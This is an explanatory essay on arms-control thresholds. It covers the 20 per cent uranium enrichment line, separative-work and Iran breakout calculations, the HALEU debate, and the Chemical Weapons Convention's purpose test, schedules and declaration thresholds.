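The 20 per cent line has a large effect on safeguards accounting. A country with 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.9 per cent has about 40 kilograms of uranium-235, or roughly half a significant quantity. At 20.1 per cent, almost identical material would count as about 1.6 significant quantities, and inspectors would aim to check it every month instead of every year.

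But a country does not break any general rule by enriching uranium past the line. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, but it does not define the word or set a maximum level of enrichment. The IAEA's categories determine how closely inspectors watch.

### Separative work

The percentage is a misleading measure of progress towards a weapon. Uranium at 20 per cent sounds less than a quarter of the way to 90 per cent, but making it takes most of the effort. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation begins with a value function, where x is the fraction of uranium-235:

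V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material becomes purer in either one. Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P × V(xₚ) + W × V(x_w) − F × V(x_f)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and each x is the corresponding fraction of uranium-235. Because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, the quantities of feed and tails follow from the product:

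F = P × (xₚ − x_w) / (x_f − x_w), and W = F − P

Take one kilogram of product at 20 per cent, made from natural uranium with tails of 0.3 per cent. The plant needs 0.197 ÷ 0.00411 = 47.93 kilograms of feed and leaves 46.93 kilograms of tails. The three values are 0.832 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is:

0.832 + (46.93 × 5.771) − (47.93 × 4.869) ≈ 38.3 SWU

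That kilogram contains 0.2 kilograms of uranium-235, so the work per kilogram of uranium-235 is about 191.6 SWU. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Enrichment | Feed per kg of product | SWU per kg of product | SWU per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the figure at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 8.2 kg | 4.7 | 126.9 | 59% |
| 10% | 23.6 kg | 17.3 | 172.8 | 81% |
| 20% | 47.9 kg | 38.3 | 191.6 | 89% |
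| 60% | 145.3 kg | 125.4 | 209.0 | 97.5% |
| 90% | 218.2 kg | 192.9 | 214.4 | 100% |

Most of the work of enrichment comes early because there is so much uranium-238 to remove. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kilograms of uranium-238. At 3.67 per cent it comes with 26, at 20 per cent with four, and at 90 per cent with about 0.1. The first stages of a cascade spin nearly all of the gas, and the last stages handle very little. An ideal cascade that enriches natural uranium to 90 per cent reaches 20 per cent about halfway through its stages, but the remaining stages do only about a tenth of the work.

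The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, says the 20 per cent line matters because about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade has been done by that point. That is a good reason to worry about uranium at 20 per cent, but it does not explain why the line is there, because the share of the effort rises smoothly from 81 per cent at 10 per cent enrichment to 89 per cent at 20.

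### Where the 20 per cent line came from

In December 1953 Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share nuclear technology with other countries. A government directive of August 1954 supported exporting research reactors, provided their fuel was "of less than weapons grade". The term had no official definition. According to Brown and Glaser, Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed one in a memorandum later that year.

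Hafstad considered uranium enriched to 10 per cent or less safe in any quantity. He thought that making a weapon from uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent would require "the utmost ingenuity", but he did not rule it out, so he proposed a cap on how much of this material any one country could hold. He was willing to go as high as 20 per cent because American research reactors, which ran on 93 per cent fuel, could switch to 20 per cent fuel with little loss of usefulness and only 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235 in the core.

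The original rule limited both the enrichment level and the quantity a country could receive, but the quantity limit soon disappeared. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold bigger ones. The core of a single reactor of one popular type could hold nearly all of a country's allowance. In 1958 the United States also abandoned the 20 per cent limit and began exporting weapon-grade fuel, sending almost 18 tons abroad by 1978. That year, worried about proliferation, it started a programme to replace this fuel with low-enriched uranium. The programme restored the 20 per cent limit but not the limit on quantity.

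American security rules also use a 20 per cent threshold, but it has a different origin. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, trace it to a study in the mid-1960s, after which the Atomic Energy Commission exempted uranium enriched to below 20 per cent from certain rules, regardless of quantity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the same threshold in 1979. It is unclear why the regulators set aside the earlier caution about quantity, because the details remain classified.

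*On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (Glaser, 2006) also reviews a technical argument for fuel enriched to just below 20 per cent. Lowering the enrichment makes fresh fuel less useful for weapons, but it also puts more uranium-238 into the reactor, some of which turns into plutonium, another bomb material. A designer who cares about both risks would therefore not simply choose the lowest level that works. However, this argument applies to research reactors and does not cover the risks of building up a large stock of the fuel.

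### The combined limits in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The American negotiators based their position on "breakout time", the time a country would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Before the deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months. They wanted at least a year, to give other governments time to respond.

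The deal imposed four main limits on enrichment:

- For 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent.
- For the same period, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms.
- For ten years, it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model. It had installed about 19,000 machines before the deal.
- For 15 years, it could enrich only at Natanz, and not at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

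The separative work formula shows why the negotiators needed all of these. Assume that each centrifuge does one SWU a year, that the tails are 0.3 per cent and that a bomb takes one significant quantity, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Starting from natural uranium, Iran would need about 5,360 SWU to bring that much to 90 per cent. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contains 203 kilograms of uranium and embodies about 940 SWU, so Iran would still have some 4,400 to do. Relaxing one limit at a time gives these results:

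| Situation | Work still to do | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| All the limits hold | 4,400 SWU | 10½ months |
| Iran holds 1,100 kg of gas at 3.67% | 1,900 SWU | 4½ months |
| Iran runs 19,000 centrifuges | 4,400 SWU | Under 3 months |
| Iran enriches its 300 kg of gas to 20% | 510 SWU | About 5 weeks |

In practice, each of Iran's oldest centrifuges did somewhat less than one SWU a year, which would bring the first figure close to the one-year breakout time that the negotiators wanted. In each of the other cases, Iran would cut its breakout time by more than half while respecting the remaining numerical limits. Iran could have accumulated any amount of low-enriched uranium if the deal had limited only the enrichment level, completing most of the enrichment work for many bombs, and it could have used its permitted centrifuges to build up a stock at 20 or 60 per cent if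 the deal had limited only their number.

The limits on sites addressed the risk of a secret plant, which would make all these calculations worthless because they assume that inspectors know about every centrifuge. Under the deal, enrichment anywhere other than Natanz was a violation, at any level and in any quantity. As with START's rule for missiles in undeclared workshops, inspectors who found the activity in the wrong place would not need to argue about its purpose. The IAEA could also monitor Iran's production of centrifuge parts and uranium ore, which would have made a secret plant harder to supply.

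Breakout time, like the range of the Backfire bomber, depends on assumptions, in this case about how well the centrifuges perform, how much uranium-235 is left in the tails, and how much enriched uranium a bomb requires. It also leaves out the time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon. But the negotiators used breakout time only to choose the deal's limits. They wrote the limits themselves in terms of things inspectors could weigh, count or locate, so Iran could comply without accepting anyone's estimate.

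### Iran's enrichment since 2018

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. In December 2020, after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated, the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to speed up the nuclear programme. Hickey, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports that by November 2021 Iran had made 113 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent and was also enriching to 60 per cent. The 20 per cent stock alone contained about 23 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly a significant quantity.

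By the summer of 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent had reached 440.9 kilograms. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it held about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with IAEA head Rafael Grossi's warning, in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), that the material could be enough for as many as ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

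Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants. Inspectors have not been able to return to the bombed sites. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency cannot establish how much material remains or where it is. Since the bombing, its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, where the reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent.

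The IAEA has never inspected the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Its inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission in November that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Even a plant too small to supply a power station would matter. On the same assumptions as before, enriching enough 60 per cent uranium for one bomb to 90 per cent takes about 126 SWU, less than a fortieth of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

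### The negotiations in 2026

Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. When American and Iranian negotiators met in February 2026, the Americans wanted Iran to dismantle its facilities at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, hand over its enriched uranium and accept terms with no expiry date. Faucon, Ward and Holliday (2026) report in *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* that Iran refused but offered, among other things, to enrich only to 1.5 per cent or to stop enriching for some years.

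The offer of 1.5 per cent was a bigger concession than it sounds. Enriching uranium to that level takes about 29 per cent of the work needed to produce weapon-grade material, compared with 59 per cent to reach 3.67 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* describes another version of Iran's proposal, in which Iran would pause enrichment for several years, then resume it to fuel its planned reactors without accumulating enriched gas. The association had not seen the proposal and relied on officials' descriptions. If Iran had kept to such terms, it would have had little enriched gas to start a breakout with, although inspectors would still have needed to find the uranium it already had.

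The American demand that Iran not enrich at all was broader but easier to define. Inspectors who found a working cascade would not have to measure its product or estimate a breakout time. SALT II's negotiators made a similar choice when they banned the SS-16 because they could not reliably tell it from another missile. But a ban also rules out uses that a limit would permit, and Iran was not willing to give those up.

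On 28 February Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, starting a war that lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. The two governments signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline, as Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports.

The American position on enrichment then became less clear. In October the vice-president, JD Vance, called for "meaningful" cuts, and Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) described it as unclear whether this meant a retreat from zero enrichment or a first step towards it. In early November Iran sent a new nuclear proposal through Qatar. A senior Iranian official said Iran would discuss the proposal only after the United States had met seven demands,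 according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Iran told the IAEA that month that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. In early December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was still willing to negotiate if it saw sincere intent from the United States. By then the agency's last estimate of the stockpile was nearly 18 months old. The two governments could agree on a new limit for the enrichment level or the stockpile's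 tonnage, but without access nobody could check that Iran was observing it.

### The argument over high-assay fuel

During the dispute over Iran's enrichment levels, nuclear engineers elsewhere were planning to use much more uranium enriched to just below 20 per cent. High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, usually means uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, although some definitions start at 5 per cent. Many new reactor designs need it. Most designers favour 19.75 per cent because more uranium-235 makes a reactor easier to design, but crossing the 20 per cent line brings much stricter treatment. NVIDIA designed chips just under the export limits for similar reasons.

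Kemp and colleagues, including Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on the first hydrogen bomb, and Frank von Hippel, a longtime specialist in nuclear security, argued in *Science* in June 2024 that the line is too high. They estimate that uranium above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon. For decades this mattered little, because only research reactors used HALEU, and in small amounts. A single power reactor of the new kind could hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. If such reactors spread, Kemp and colleagues warn, a country could own enough material for a bomb without enriching uranium past the line.

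They asked Congress to order a review by experts from the American weapons laboratories, with independent scrutiny. Ahead of that review, they proposed either keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 per cent enrichment or guarding significant quantities of anything above that level as strictly as weapons material. This would return the threshold roughly to the level that Hafstad had considered safe in any amount.

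Cosgrove and Read (2024) replied in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* that the article had exaggerated the danger. They doubted that its estimation method works at such low enrichment and complained that it had quoted a former weapons designer selectively. They accepted its call for a review but objected to presuming that the review would recommend a lower limit.

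Cosgrove and Read's better argument is about cost. Kemp and colleagues wrote that a limit of 10 to 12 per cent would have only modest economic consequences for many designs. Cosgrove and Read found that the source for this claim, the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors, hardly discussed enrichment. They argue that under the limit some small reactors would become unviable and fast reactors could not run on uranium at all. Designers of fast reactors might then turn to plutonium, which would run counter to the limit's purpose of preventing proliferation.

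But in an open letter, the American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, pointed out that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also objected to the United States unilaterally changing a threshold that countries had agreed on through the IAEA. The safety record is reassuring about inspections, but it is based on small quantities of HALEU, which Kemp and colleagues agree were not much of a problem. The objection to acting alone is stronger, because a reactor exporter that followed a stricter limit could lose customers to one that did not.

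Neither side can publicly settle how difficult it would be to build a HALEU weapon. Cosgrove and Read concede that quantifying the difficulty is nearly impossible without classified information, and the same is true of the estimate they criticise. In January 2025 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, the NNSA (2025), said that its laboratories had regularly evaluated the risks, mostly in classified reports. It was also finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but no such report appears to have come out since. US law still directs the Department of Energy to support HALEU production, as the GAO, Congress's auditor, notes.

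Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has since proposed a narrower change. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) suggests that any stock of HALEU containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235 should receive the same protection as a comparable stock of highly enriched uranium. At present, no amount of HALEU qualifies for the strictest category. Like Hafstad's original rule, this one would combine an enrichment level with a quantity. It would let designers keep their fuel but make them pay for more guards. The guards would protect against theft but would not stop a government from using its own fuel for a bomb.

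### Why the line has lasted

The 20 per cent line is a convention informed by physics. Weapons become harder to make as enrichment falls, and below some level they become impossible, so there is a physical reason to have a limit, but not to set it at exactly 20 per cent. Hafstad put the safe level at 10 per cent but accepted a higher limit for the sake of reactor customers, on a condition that later officials forgot.

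An arbitrary threshold can still work well if people can reliably measure whether it has been crossed. Inspectors can determine uranium's enrichment from a small sample, even from dust. In early 2023 the IAEA found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow, where Iran had declared production at up to 60 per cent. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations. The two sides disagreed about the cause but did not have to argue about what "highly enriched" meant.

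The 20 per cent line also benefited from having little civilian material near it. Power reactors used fuel at 3 to 5 per cent, bombs typically used uranium above 90 per cent, and the research reactors in between needed only small amounts. A line at 15 or 25 per cent would have divided almost all the material the same way. The ABM negotiators' figure of 5 kilometres per second had a similar advantage because it fell between the speeds of two groups of missiles. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) removes this advantage, because with tonnes of fuel at 19.75 per cent, the exact position of the line would matter.

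Governments have good reason to be slow to change the 20 per cent threshold for highly enriched uranium. Because the IAEA and national regulators all use the same figure, an inspector in one country and an exporter in another can classify a shipment the same way without consulting each other. If the United States alone adopted 12 per cent, fuel enriched to between 12 and 20 per cent would be weapons-usable under American rules and low enriched everywhere else. Adding a quantity limit for HALEU would be less disruptive, because countries could keep the shared definition of highly enriched uranium and still treat a ten-tonne reactor core differently from a laboratory sample.

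## The Chemical Weapons Convention: purpose, production and precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, makes the legality of most chemicals depend on their intended use, because a chemist can identify the contents of a drum but cannot tell from them whether the owner plans to make ink or mustard gas. With uranium, by contrast, an inspector can measure whether a sample is above or below the 20 per cent enrichment line. The Convention also lists chemicals, with thresholds in kilograms and tonnes, to determine what governments must report.

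The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Its members meet every year as the Conference of the States Parties, which can adopt decisions on how to interpret the treaty. Several of the definitions now depend on those decisions as much as on the original text.

### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention classifies toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Arms control specialists call this purpose test the general purpose criterion.

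A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". This covers a great many ordinary substances, including the chlorine that disinfects drinking water and most strong medicines. They would all be weapons if the Convention did not permit four groups of purposes:

- Industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities.
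- Protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks.
- Military uses that do not rely on poisoning people, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel.
- Law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a toxic chemical unless an exception applies. START's presumption about large bombers has the same structure, but its exception depends on technical data instead of the owner's purpose.

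The definition also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with them. These items and the chemicals count "together or separately", so an empty shell built to spread mustard gas is a chemical weapon, and so is a tank of mustard gas without any shells. Inspectors can judge the shell more easily because its design is evidence of its purpose.

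A purpose test covers poisons that have not been invented yet. If a government makes a newly discovered nerve agent for use in war, it violates the Convention immediately, even though no treaty names the substance.

### Quantity as evidence of intent

Governments can lie about their intentions, so the drafters added the condition about types and quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. An ink company that uses 60 tonnes a year and stores 15 has three months' supply, which a careful manufacturer might hold. A state-owned ink works that uses 10 tonnes a year and stores 300 has enough for 30 years. Its director may insist that all of it is for ink, but the quantity is not consistent with that purpose, so the Convention does not exempt the stock.

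The type of chemical can also be evidence of purpose. A defence laboratory can explain having a few grams of the nerve agent sarin by its need to test gas masks, but an ink factory could not explain having any.

The Convention applies this reasoning to factories through a numerical threshold. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes equipment designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 for the final stage of making certain chemicals. These include any chemical that could serve as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. A 50-tonne plant built to make such a chemical therefore meets the definition even if the chemical appears on no list. The definition exempts plants with a capacity below one tonne, and plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3 per cent of the output, provided that these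 latter plants are subject to declaration and inspection.

Quantity is weaker evidence when the civil industry is large. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it in huge amounts to make plastics. If a plant makes 100,000 tonnes a year, 50 missing tonnes are only 0.05 per cent of its output and could be a measurement error. The quantity test works best for chemicals whose civil uses are small compared with what an army would want.

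### Law enforcement and the Moscow theatre siege

The Convention does not define "law enforcement", but it defines a riot control agent, such as tear gas, as a chemical outside its lists that quickly causes irritation or disabling physical effects that "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. Police may use these agents, but armies may not use them "as a method of warfare", in the words of a draft from the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva that negotiated the treaty. Whether using tear gas is legal therefore depends on the purpose.

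The word "including" in "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" suggests that law enforcement is wider than riot control and that police may sometimes use other toxic chemicals. The treaty probably needed some such allowance, because otherwise the drugs used in lethal injections would have counted as chemical weapons. But the text does not specify which other chemicals police may use, or how.

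On 23 October 2002, armed Chechen attackers took 979 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. Early on 26 October, Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the theatre to knock out the attackers, then stormed the building. *Fentanyl and its derivatives*, a medical review, reports that 130 hostages died, 125 of them from the aerosol. The authorities did not tell medical teams beforehand that they would use an aerosol, or identify it afterwards.

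Four days after the event, the Russian health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, confirmed that the aerosol contained derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* recounts that the Russian authorities never disclosed the aerosol's exact composition. They argued that the compounds were not lethal and that the Convention therefore did not prohibit them. In 2012 a British defence laboratory identified the fentanyl derivatives carfentanil and remifentanil in samples from the siege.

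The definition of a toxic chemical includes one that causes only "temporary incapacitation", so the argument that the compounds were not lethal fails. A better argument for Russia is that the purpose test allowed the operation, because its forces were freeing hostages from criminals in its own capital, which most people would call law enforcement, and they used the quantity needed to fill a theatre.

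In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered the Dubrovka siege under the right to life, not the Chemical Weapons Convention, and did not decide whether the gas was a chemical weapon. *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M* (Odynova, 2011) reports that the court accepted the decision to use the gas but faulted the planning of the rescue, and ordered Russia to pay about €1.25 million.

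### The 2021 decision on aerosols

On 1 December 2021 the Conference narrowed the exception by deciding that using chemicals that act on the central nervous system, including fentanyl and its relatives, as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021).

The decision relied on the condition about types and quantities, which requires the chemical to suit the purpose even when police have a permitted one. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had found that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and police need it to work fast. Nobody can adjust the dose for each person in a theatre as a doctor can for a patient. The review that covers the British laboratory's findings also describes an experiment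 on mice in which the concentration of fentanyl that killed half the animals was only about 1.4 times the one that halved their breathing rate. Mice are an imperfect guide to people, but the deaths in Moscow also suggest that the safety margin is low.

The OPCW's announcement (2021) lists 52 countries as co-sponsors. According to the OPCW's meeting record (2021), 85 states voted in favour, 10 voted against and 33 abstained. Russia, China and Iran were among those that voted against.

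Russia had set out its objections that March, when the draft had 32 sponsors, in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021). It objected that the draft neither listed the chemicals nor gave criteria for identifying them. It also argued that almost any chemical that affects the body involves the central nervous system through the nerves, so the term could cover anything. The final decision answers these objections only in part. It describes chemicals that act "primarily" on the central nervous system and whose effects usually go beyond temporary irritation, which clearly covers fentanyl and clearly excludes ordinary tear gas. States would still argue over a substance with both kinds of effect. But chemists can make many variants of fentanyl, so a government could have evaded a list by choosing a variant it omitted.

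The Russian paper also warned of harm to medicine and industry, citing inhaled drugs. This objection is weak because the decision covers only law enforcement, not other permitted purposes. Russia's observation that no international agreement defines "law enforcement" is stronger, since governments can still disagree about whether an operation against armed rebels is police work or war.

The main legal objection came from Russia, which argued that the draft created new obligations and therefore required a treaty amendment that the parties would have to ratify. Any state can block an amendment by voting against it at the amendment conference, so this route would have given Russia a veto. The sponsors maintained that they were only clarifying what the text already meant, which the Conference may do by majority. Their reading is reasonable, but later interpretations carry most weight in international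 law when all the parties share them, and a government that voted against this one can still say that it never agreed.

Russia had also changed its position since the siege. In its 2021 paper, it accepted that incapacitating chemicals are toxic chemicals under Article II, which contradicts its earlier argument that non-lethal compounds fell outside the Convention. That left the meaning of "law enforcement" as the main point in dispute.

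The decision is narrow and does not cover a sedative that police deliver by dart. It rests expressly on "the current state of scientific and technological progress", so the advisory board has to keep reviewing the science.

### Production, processing and consumption

The Convention also has to monitor a civil chemical industry that is doing nothing wrong, and for this purpose it uses definitions that do not mention intent. Article II defines three things that a company can do with a chemical:

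| Term | Definition in Article II |
|---|---|
| Production | The chemical's "formation through chemical reaction" |
| Processing | A "physical process, such as formulation, extraction and purification", after which the chemical is still the same chemical |
| Consumption | The chemical's "conversion into another chemical via a chemical reaction" |

The terms describe what happens to the molecules of one particular chemical. Production creates them, processing moves or mixes them without changing them, and consumption turns them into something else. Here is how they apply to a batch of thiodiglycol:

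| Step | What happens to the thiodiglycol | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Company A reacts simpler chemicals and obtains 40 tonnes | It forms | Production |
| Company A distils the batch to remove impurities | It stays the same and becomes purer | Processing |
| Company B mixes 15 tonnes with dyes to make ink | It stays the same inside a mixture | Processing |
| Company C reacts 25 tonnes to make an additive for plastics | It becomes another chemical | Consumption |

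Under the Convention, Company B neither "uses up" its thiodiglycol nor "produces" ink, though it might say it does both. The thiodiglycol is still in the ink, and somebody could in principle separate it out. Company C, by contrast, has used up its share. The Convention's definitions are better than everyday language at capturing what matters for arms control, which is whether the dangerous molecule still exists.

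A single reaction can count as both consumption and production. If a fourth company turned thiodiglycol into mustard gas, it would consume the thiodiglycol and produce the mustard gas. Anyone applying the terms therefore has to specify the chemical first.

Inspectors can check all this from plant records, equipment and samples. A reaction that forms thiodiglycol counts as production whether it takes place in a university, an ink works or an arms factory. Its purpose affects whether it is legal, but not whether it is production.

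### Precursors and key components

The Convention includes precursors in its definition of chemical weapons because a ban on finished toxic chemicals alone would let a government complete every production step but the last and stockpile the result. It defines a precursor as any "chemical reactant which takes part at any stage" in making a toxic chemical, "by whatever method".

The phrase "at any stage" makes this definition very broad. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas, but so are the chemicals that react to form thiodiglycol, and the chemicals that react to form those. The chain eventually leads back to the basic raw materials of the chemical industry. The word "reactant" excludes things such as solvents that do not react and the vessels that hold the ingredients. For the rest, the drafters relied on the purpose test, under which a precursor is not a chemical weapon if its owner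 intends a permitted use and holds an amount consistent with that use.

The Convention singles out one kind of precursor because of binary weapons. A binary shell holds two chemicals in separate compartments that mix to form a nerve agent only after firing. Until then, the shell contains no finished nerve agent, so a government might claim that it has no chemical weapon. The Convention rules out this claim by stating that precursors include any "key component" of a binary or multicomponent system. Article II defines a key component as the precursor that does most to make the final product toxic and that reacts quickly with the system's other chemicals.

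A key component must play the most important role in determining the toxicity of the final product and must react rapidly with the other chemicals in the system. An ingredient that takes days to react does not qualify, because it would be of no use in a shell in flight. An ingredient that fails either requirement can still be an ordinary precursor, so its owner gains little by arguing that it is not a key component.

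### The schedules and their thresholds

Inspectors cannot watch every company that handles a precursor in this broad sense. An annex to the Convention contains three schedules of chemicals that governments must monitor. The UK government (2016) explains in its guidance for companies that the schedules are roughly based on a chemical's relevance to chemical warfare and the extent of its commercial use.

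Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including sarin and mustard gas. The *Annexure on Chemicals*, published by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), gives the criteria for listing. A chemical is a candidate if some country has developed, made, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It may also qualify because it closely resembles a listed chemical in structure and has similar properties, because it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or because it is a precursor for the final stage of making a listed poison. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and control*, states may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties to the Convention.

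Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use. Part A lists toxic chemicals and Part B lists precursors, among them thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene. A country must declare a plant site to the OPCW when its activity exceeds a threshold:

| Category | Example | Activity that counts | Declare above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | Ricin | Production | 100 grams a year |
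| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kilogram a year |
| Schedule 2A, other chemicals | Amiton, a former pesticide | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kilograms a year |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Production | 30 tonnes a year |

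Schedule 1 also has upper limits. A laboratory that makes these chemicals for research or medicine may produce no more than 10 kilograms a year. Each country may have one "single small-scale facility" for larger amounts, and one other site that makes up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work such as testing masks. Both sites must declare their production even if it is less than 100 grams. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes.

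The process definitions determine who has to report. In the thiodiglycol example, companies A, B and C each handled more than a tonne, so their government must declare all three sites. If thiodiglycol were in Schedule 3, the government would declare only company A, which produced 40 tonnes, because processing and consumption do not count under that schedule. A Schedule 2 site must be declared if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to pass it in the next year. For Schedule 3, only the previous year and the next year count.

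Routine inspections start at higher quantities than declarations. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, so a site handling five tonnes of thiodiglycol is declared but not normally inspected.

Another category covers plants that make organic chemicals not listed on any of the schedules. Governments declare a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. The British guidance says these plants are included because their equipment is versatile. The concern is more about what a plant could make than what it does make.

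### The ban is wider than the schedules

Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules, but the Convention still prohibits its use as a weapon. The German army released it at Ypres in 1915, and OPCW investigators have found that it was used in attacks in Syria. A cylinder of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to gas people with it, even if no government had to declare the cylinder.

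Article II states that the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", and the 2021 decision repeats that the prohibitions are "not limited to chemicals specifically listed". Like the IAEA's significant quantities, the thresholds determine how closely inspectors watch. Making 500 kilograms of thiodiglycol for mustard gas violates the ban even though the amount is below the threshold, and a company can declare 5,000 tonnes for ink without violating it.

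The Convention's general ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but compliance is hard to check because it depends on intent. The schedules list specific chemicals, which makes compliance easy to check, and without them inspectors would have no starting point among the world's chemical plants. But the lists are incomplete, so if the treaty relied on them alone, a new agent would be legal until somebody listed it.

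A government that secretly develops an unlisted agent breaks the Convention but has no duty to declare the chemical itself, so routine inspections may never cover it. Other governments then have to rely on intelligence or request a challenge inspection.

### Intermediates and captive use

Chemists often make a product in several steps, and a scheduled chemical may form in one step and react away in the next without leaving the pipework. This is called captive use. Read literally, the Convention's definition counts it as production because the chemical formed through a reaction, even though the company never sells or stores the chemical and may hardly think of it as a separate substance. National authorities handled such cases differently, so a company might have to declare a plant in one country but not an identical plant in another.

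In the OPCW's *Understanding of the Concept of “Captive Use”* (2004), the Conference decided that production of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals includes intermediates, by-products and waste products that a plant makes and consumes within a defined manufacturing sequence. These count if they are chemically stable and last long enough "to make isolation from the manufacturing stream possible", even though the plant does not normally isolate them.

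A plant must count an intermediate if somebody could take it out of the process. An operator could divert a chemical that survives for hours in a holding tank, but not one that exists for a fraction of a second, and declaring the short-lived one would not help inspectors. The decision thus interprets "formation through chemical reaction" in terms of capability, as SALT II did with aircraft.

This test does not depend on whether the company wants the chemical. US regulations (*15 C.F.R. Part 710*) define a by-product as something made "without a separate commercial intent", but under the 2004 decision, making a stable by-product of no commercial interest still counts as production.

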